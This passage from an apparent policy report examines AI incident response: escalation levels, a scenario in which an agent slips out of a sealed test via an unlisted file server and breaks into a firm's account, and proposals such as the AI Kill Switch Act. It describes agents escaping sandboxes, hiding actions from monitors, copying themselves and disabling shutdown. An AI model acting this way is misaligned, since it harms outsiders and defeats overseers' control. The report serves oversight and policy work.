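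| 3. Serious breach | An agent reaches the internet from a sealed run, gains administrator control or alters logs | Software stops the run; the responder may stop every run of that model | At once | Chief executive within 2 hours; affected outsiders within 4; authorities within 24 | Head of safety and an outside assessor, jointly |
| 4. Lost containment | Activity continues after the stop, or a copy is running outside Quillmere | The incident commander, who may cut off the whole research network | At once | Authorities, cloud providers and likely targets, within 1 hour | The board's safety committee, after an outside review |

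A responder can check each trigger in a log without judging how dangerous the model is. The legal deadlines still apply wherever they are shorter.

In the May 2026 paper on loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher grades severity differently, by how much infrastructure someone has to shut down. A Class 0 incident requires shutting down no more than a single data centre, and the developer can stop it without outside help. In Class 1, authorities restrict critical infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or cutting parts of the network. Class 2 requires widespread emergency shutdowns, including of power, with catastrophic side effects.

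These classes are too coarse for a company's duty rota, since everything in Quillmere's first three levels would fit in Class 0 or below it. They are more useful for deciding where the company's plan has to connect with a government's. Quillmere can cut off its own network at Level 4, but it can't close somebody else's cloud region.

Gruetzemacher also separates circuit-breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, from escalatory measures, which people authorise step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers suit accidents, while escalatory measures suit a system that actively resists control. Because a responder can't always tell which kind of incident is under way, Quillmere stops serious breaches automatically, as if they were accidents, but restarts slowly, as if the model might resist control again. It also follows the paper's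 rule that a broken circuit-breaker should leave the system disconnected.

### A weekend alert, hour by hour

At 02:10 on a Saturday, a monitor reports that an agent in a sealed coding test has logged in to a shared file server that isn't on its list of permitted tools. This is a Level 2 trigger. The security responder opens the alert at 02:14 and phones the researcher on call.

The researcher thinks that the test needs the server and that somebody forgot to list it. The run has been going for three days, and the results are due on Monday. This is plausible, but the researcher can't find anything in writing to support it. At 02:40 the responder pauses the run and saves its state so the work isn't lost. The researcher can take an objection to the head of safety, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.

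The responder then calls the head of security, who is on a flight. The plan allows 15 minutes for an answer. At 03:00 a named deputy becomes incident commander without needing anyone's approval.

At 04:20 the team finds that the agent used the file server to reach the internet and logged in to a small software firm's account with a password it had found online. The monitor missed this because the traffic came from the server. The incident is now at Level 3, and the responder stops every run of the same model, including two that belong to other teams.

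By 05:00 the research director is arguing by phone that those two runs never touched the server and should resume. The commander records the objection and refuses, because nobody has checked the runs yet. The chief executive learns of the incident at 06:00. At 07:30 the commander tells the software firm which account the agent entered and whom to call, though Quillmere still doesn't know why it happened.

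At 10:00 an engineer from outside the research group compares the list of stopped runs with the processors still in use. One copy of the model is still running for an unregistered demonstration. The responder stops it. Quillmere notifies the authorities that afternoon.

On Monday the research team asks to restart. The head of safety and the outside assessor refuse, because the team has closed the route through the server but can't explain why the agent went looking for one. They approve a limited restart on Thursday, without internet tools and with a review a week later.

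### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Quillmere stops first and reviews later at Level 2 and above because a paused run can resume from its saved state, whereas nobody can undo a break-in. Confirming first makes more sense at Level 1, where the limit has worked and constant pauses would halt a lot of harmless research. Confirming first can also be better for a released model, since a sudden shutdown could hurt the people who depend on it.

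Stopping first has a drawback even when each pause is short. If most alerts turn out to be false, researchers will press responders to ignore them or will move their work to systems with less monitoring. Quillmere would need to track its false alarms and fix bad triggers so that tired staff don't have to guess which alerts matter.

The choice between one commander and a committee is harder. OpenAI's technical report notes that recognising misaligned behaviour may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and later-stage training. A committee brings that knowledge together, but it's hard to convene in the middle of the night. A single commander can act at once but is more likely to misunderstand the evidence. In the scenario, for example, the responder knew less about the coding test than the researcher did.

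Quillmere lets one person stop a run and gives nobody a veto over the stop. Specialists advise the commander, and the more serious restarts need more than one approval, so most mistakes will be needless stops. A careless responder could still interrupt several teams' work, so only the commander may cut off the whole network.

The team that wants to resume a run usually understands it best, so it should write the case for a restart. But it usually has a deadline too, so it should not approve the restart, except at Level 1. The head of safety may know less about the run and take longer to decide. Because the head of safety also works for the same chief executive as the team, a Level 3 restart needs an outsider's signature as well.

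The US standards institute NIST replaced its 2012 incident guide in April 2025. The current version treats assigning roles and authority as part of ordinary governance, before any incident, and expects organisations to apply set criteria when they begin recovery. For an AI developer, those criteria could be:

- an explanation of what the model did and why, using reports from every team that saw earlier signs;
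- a replay of the recorded activity, showing that the new controls would stop it;
- a count of the model's copies by someone outside the research team;
- a restricted first period, which Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", with a date for deciding whether to lift the restrictions.

OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before the company restored limited access.

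### What a needless stop costs

A rough calculation, using assumed figures for Quillmere, shows why a responder should be able to stop a single run on weak evidence. Pausing one run for 12 hours leaves 1,000 processors idle at $3 an hour each and takes 120 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, so a needless stop costs $60,000. Stopping a run only after an agent has broken into another company costs $20 million. Quillmere bears $5 million of that in investigation and delayed research, and outsiders bear the other $15 million.

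If a pause always prevents the break-in, it is worth making whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.3%, which is the $60,000 cost of the pause divided by the $20 million cost of a break-in. For a halt to all research, at an assumed cost of $3 million, the threshold is 15%.

| What stops for 12 hours | Cost if needless | Break-even chance, counting everyone's losses | Break-even chance, counting only Quillmere's losses |
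|---|---|---|---|
| One run | $60,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| All research | $3 million | 15% | 60% |

The last column shows the size of the conflict of interest in company control. A company that ignores outsiders' losses will wait for evidence four times as strong as one that counts them, even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

The result also depends on the quality of the alerts. Suppose Quillmere gets 200 Level 2 alerts a year and pauses a run each time, at a total cost of $12 million. If one alert in 100 would otherwise lead to a break-in, the pauses prevent $40 million of losses. If it is one in 1,000, they prevent only $4 million, less than the pauses cost, and Quillmere should improve its alerts. If a pause works only half the time, every threshold in the table doubles. A small chance of a far worse outcome lowers the thresholds. For example, if one late stop in 1,000 cost $10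 billion, the threshold for pausing a single run would fall to 0.2%.

Monitoring may cost more than needless pauses. OpenAI's new system adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If Quillmere monitored $250 million of computing a year, the added computing would cost $50 million, about four times as much as its 200 pauses.

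A real incident can disrupt work for days even when it is caught early. In September, a model in training at OpenAI found a way onto the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI still paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its safeguards, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

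### Drills, and plans that exist only on paper

A developer can test its monitors by replaying an old incident, as OpenAI did with the recorded activity from July. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But a replay doesn't test the people who receive the alert, and on 27 June those people advised against stopping.

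A drill has to include those people. In the simplest kind, staff talk through a scenario, which is easy to organise and a good way to discover that two people each think the other is in charge. In a more demanding live drill, the team has to stop a real but unimportant run. The organisers page the on-call team without warning at a weekend, make the head of security unavailable, and have a researcher argue for continuing the run. They can also start an unregistered copy of the model beforehand and see whether anyone finds it.

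Drills should record separately when the alert went out, when someone opened it, when someone decided to stop the system and when the last copy produced its last output. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only part of the time between the decision and the last output. A live drill costs about as much as a needless stop, so Quillmere could run one every month for $720,000 a year.

Outsiders can judge a plan by asking for the same four times from real incidents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will see records of interventions, and METR will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A table of the four times for each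 incident would show more about how OpenAI's plan works than its text does.

Several other signs suggest that a plan exists only on paper:

- The person on call has the authority to stop a run but needs someone else's password to do it.
- The plan names a decision-maker but no deputy.
- Nobody has ever stopped a run that turned out to be harmless. With imperfect alerts, this probably means that staff wait too long or fear the consequences of being wrong.
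- Nobody has ever refused or delayed a restart.
- Staff can't produce a current list of running copies within an hour.
- The text hasn't changed since the last incident or drill.

None of these is proof by itself. A small developer with few risky runs might truthfully report no unnecessary stops. An assessor could settle the question by choosing a night, triggering a test alert and seeing who responds.

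## Proposals for when regulators should take over

An outside assessor can check whether a developer's plan works, but the developer can still rewrite or ignore it. Several proposals would therefore give someone outside the company a role in the response. They range from a pact among the companies, which gives the state no new power, to a law that lets an official order a shutdown.

### A pact among developers

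In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan would have frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Perez describes the mechanism as a series of checkpoints, where the companies promise not to pass a defined capability level until they meet stated conditions.

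A checkpoint at least includes a restart rule, because a company may continue once it meets the conditions. But nobody could enforce the pact, and Amodei concedes that some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The pact governs when capabilities may advance, but Perez points out that it doesn't settle who may step in when a running system does harm.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who heads xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would have done nothing about the July breach, which began in research.

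### Reports that bring in the government

The testing organisation Apollo Research has proposed a modest role for government. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, based on specific claims, such as that it can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it.

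Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes that the agency receiving an incident report should coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, for example, the agency would bring together government specialists in AI security, bioweapons and pandemics. Afterwards it could investigate with extensive access to the model and require developers to improve the classifiers that failed.

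The best part of the proposal is its definition of an incident, which includes near misses that California's SB 53 mostly leaves out. A failed safeguard counts even if nobody was hurt, because it weakens the argument that the model is safe. But the developer writes the claims in that argument, and a company that makes few or vague claims will have fewer incidents to report. Someone would therefore have to reject weak arguments before the model is released.

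Ortega's outline doesn't give the agency explicit power to take a model offline. The company would mostly keep control of its system while the government organised the rest of the response.

### Supervisors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators permanently also came from Amodei's September essay. These embedded evaluators would check whether each company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

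Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues find three parts of it missing: pay that doesn't come from the company, a series of escalating steps, and a power to act at the final step. They add that such a power only helps if someone uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but didn't use its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

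Anthropic has also asked for legislation. Its June 2026 framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a system of ratings and assignments to stop them from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out further principles for AI laws.

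In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more complete design, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would have federal examiners test each large developer's models and inspect its practices from the outset, with a dedicated team modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Every safety framework would have to meet minimum federal standards and state the conditions under which the company will stop development or deployment. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute.

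ARI also proposes an emergency power for unforeseen dangers that the standards don't cover. Senior officials in named offices could halt development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. The order would also lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period, but ARI doesn't specify its length.

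The blueprint covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. The compute threshold has the same weakness as those in state law. ARI acknowledges this weakness and wants the regulator to eventually replace the threshold with a definition based on capabilities.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

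The best-known bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers such technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

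The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model causes one if it does any of the following "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend;
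- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Three of the four triggers require no injury, which is a big improvement on SB 53. The last is probably too broad, because it could cover a commercial coding assistant that cheats on a task. But the order must be proportionate, so a trivial incident shouldn't lead to a shutdown.

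After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request is treated as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

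The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. A failed California bill on companion chatbots included a simple restart condition. After a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the operator, so the company would still have made the decision.

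Perez calls the Kill Switch bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, a model and every derivative they controlled. In early October 2026 the Kill Switch bill had one cosponsor, Moran, and had gone to a House subcommittee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

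The text of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raises the concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the date counts against this. The sponsors used the breach to promote a bill that was already written, which may explain why its exception for testing fits the breach so badly.

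### Orders to cloud companies, and a stop by contract

Perez would apply the emergency power to the infrastructure an agent depends on. The agency that oversees the system could order cloud companies, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, affect other users as little as possible, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. It would also set the conditions for resuming the activity and name who may certify that they have been met, an issue no other proposal addresses as directly.

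The power would be useless if those firms had no working controls, so Perez pairs it with a duty to stay able to stop the system at each site. Perez also proposes a shared plan, written before deployment, that binds every firm whose help would be needed for a stop. The law should also require firms to authenticate stop commands, because a system that obeys anyone who sounds official is easy to hijack.

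*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a system of supervision that would start without a law. Developers would sign a contract that puts a supervisor inside each company, paid from a pooled fund, whom the chief executive could not dismiss. The supervisor could block actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. An emergency stop would be brief, only an independent body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

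The independent body is the weak part of the design. The paper's own term sheet describes a group of five to seven people who judge companies' published answers and issue updates every six months. It states that the group is not a regulator and doesn't evaluate models. Such a group would struggle to decide over a weekend whether a stop should continue.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measure | Time limit | Appeal | Restart rule |
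|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing pact | An agreed capability level | The companies | Hold back further progress | Until the conditions are met | None set out | The agreed conditions |
| Ortega | An event that weakens the security case | A government agency | Coordinated containment; compulsory improvements | 24 hours to report; none on containment | None set out | None set out |
| Embedded evaluators | None needed; access is permanent | Outside evaluators | Reports, with no power to stop | None | None | None |
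| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior federal officials | Halt or recall | 72 hours, unless officials go to court | Court review | Resolving the dispute, if one caused the halt |
| Kill Switch bill | A covered incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Anything from suspending accounts to shutdown | None | Petition within 48 hours; court within 60 days | None |
| Perez | Serious, imminent harm | The overseeing agency | Orders to cloud firms, gateways and hosts | Short, renewable on fresh evidence | Prompt review | Written into each order |
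| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A listed action; evidence rules still to be written | A supervisor under contract | Block the action | Short, unless the independent body extends it | Fast appeal | Left to the contract |

### Whether officials know enough

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. The Deepwater Horizon spill supports his point, since officials could veto anything BP did but had few people who understood deep-water wells.

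The Kill Switch bill would leave the controls with the developer. Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This addresses the worry that officials would operate the controls incorrectly, but someone would still have to judge when to use them.

ARI proposes building the expertise before an emergency, with dedicated funding, special hiring powers and examiners who already know the company. That seems right, but it would take years. ARI also doubts that the government could continuously examine every developer for every risk, and would eventually let accredited private firms share the work under federal supervision.

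Even a well-staffed agency would have trouble containing an incident in its first hours. OpenAI's responders had full access on 19 July and still took more than five hours to begin stopping runs. An outside official would probably have been slower. Officials have a much better chance of improving decisions that take days, such as whether the company has found every copy and whether it may restart.

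### Mistaken and political stops

Thierer also thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a rogue system. The June order against Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. The administration that issued the order was already quarrelling with the company, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the order's grounds as "undefined national security concerns".

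Supporters of a public power reply that the June order shows what happens without a proper law. A statute can name the officials who may act, define the evidence they need and set when the order expires. ARI's version demands the most of the government, which must go to court to keep a halt in place. Under the Kill Switch bill, the company has to challenge the order and stays offline in the meantime. Developers lose customers quickly, so that difference could decide whether a weak order survives.

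A new law would limit political stops only if the government had to use it instead of other powers. The Kill Switch bill amends only the Homeland Security Act, so officials could still use export controls when an event didn't qualify as a covered incident. ARI wants its system to replace ad hoc intervention, but its blueprint doesn't mention export controls.

Shutting down a model by honest mistake can also do damage if hospitals or banks depend on it. The Kill Switch bill would require the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, and to consider making companies switch users to a backup or an earlier version. Perez would separately require essential services to maintain a minimum level of service without AI, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. This would be expensive, but it would also protect them from ordinary outages.

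### Whether orders would discourage reports

A developer that expects reporting an incident to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Much of what the public knows about the incidents in the summer of 2026 came from companies that searched their own records and published what they found. Anthropic might have searched less thoroughly if each incident it found could have led to a model being taken offline.

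ARI's proposal would bar penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure and would protect whistleblowers. The Kill Switch bill would require Homeland Security to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. Neither fully answers the objection, because a company may fear a halt much more than a fine, and an honest report could still supply the evidence for a halt.

A better answer is to make officials less dependent on the company's reports. Resident examiners could read incident logs themselves. Perez suggests also getting reports from the businesses that deploy AI systems, which often see failures before the developer does. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to inform the developer first. These businesses would not see a test that never leaves the developer's network, so examiners matter most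 for internal models.

Thierer also worries that companies will meet the government's standard and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". ARI proposes raising the standard at each review as better methods prove effective. That could help, but it would give developers a reason to keep quiet about costly safeguards that the regulator might then make compulsory.

### Copies beyond an order's reach

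An American order binds American companies, but it can't recall published weights, and a developer may have no control over a model that has copied itself abroad. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms.

Perez's proposed orders to cloud companies would reach further than an order to the developer because they could stop a copy of the AI system that someone else was running, but they would have no force abroad. The response to Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008, depended on a voluntary coalition of security firms and internet registries. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

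Another idea is to build the limit into the chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This could work across borders and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time. It would also give whoever controls the renewals enormous power over other countries' computing, and those countries would have a strong reason to buy chips that don't need renewal.

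Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a costly stop could leave the contract or move the work to another jurisdiction. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and the stops would take effect only once enough companies had signed. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

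A national power would still have some use. In June and July, developers or other known companies controlled the services the models ran on, so an order could have reached them.

### What the proposals would have changed

The exception for testing is the biggest flaw in the Kill Switch bill. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running in July, was structured testing in any ordinary sense. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a serious defence. A lawyer could still argue that the exception stopped applying once the agents broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Ortega also covers only publicly deployed systems, although there is a footnote saying that the same method could apply to internal ones.

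| Proposal | Applies to a model in testing? | June order against Anthropic | July breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing pact | Yes, if a checkpoint covers development | No change | Probably no change |
| Ortega | No, unless extended | Could have required a repair without a withdrawal | Early report, if extended |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Could have tested the claimed bypass | Might have connected the early warnings |
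| ARI | Yes | Halt ends on 15 June unless officials go to court | Could have prevented the 7 July restart |
| Kill Switch bill | Excluded, at least until it escapes | No covered incident, so no order under the bill | Might have found the last copies sooner |
| Perez | Probably, since the trigger is the activity | Would have required reasons and restart conditions | Little change without earlier reports |
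| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Yes, if the developer has signed | No change, since a contract can't bind the government | Could have prevented the 7 July restart |

ARI's rules would have made the clearest difference in June. The order took effect on the evening of Friday 12 June, so officials would have had until Monday evening to file in court. They might well have lost on the public evidence, which suggests that weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 could then have returned about two weeks earlier than it did. If officials had secret evidence, a judge would at least have seen it.

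Ortega's approach might have avoided the withdrawal. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have weakened the model's security case, and the agency could have required a better classifier, much the same repair that eventually satisfied the Commerce Department. But the model would have stayed available in the meantime, which was risky while nobody knew how serious the bypass was.

In the July incident, knowledge of the early warnings mattered more than the power to halt. No official is known to have heard about the agents' behaviour before the attack, so even the strongest shutdown power would have gone unused. OpenAI was already stopping the test when it connected the breach to its own models on 20 July. A Kill Switch order could still have helped after that, because inspectors would have checked the shutdown that staff reported on 23 July and might have found the version that kept running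 until 29 July.

To prevent the attack, someone had to keep the evaluations off after 5 July. An examiner or supervisor who had seen the reports from late May and 27 June could have told OpenAI's leaders about the message board, which they didn't know existed. Amodei's evaluators could also have told them, but could then only have tried to persuade them to keep the evaluations off. Under the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the supervisor could have refused the restart, if the list of blocked actions covered agents that had escaped a sandbox as well as agents the company chose to let out.

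ARI's emergency power might have failed on 5 July, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed and a court could reasonably have doubted that severe harm was imminent. The ordinary part of the blueprint would have worked better. If OpenAI's framework had required it to stop after losing an internal service to its own agents, examiners could have held the company to its own rule without predicting an attack on anyone else.
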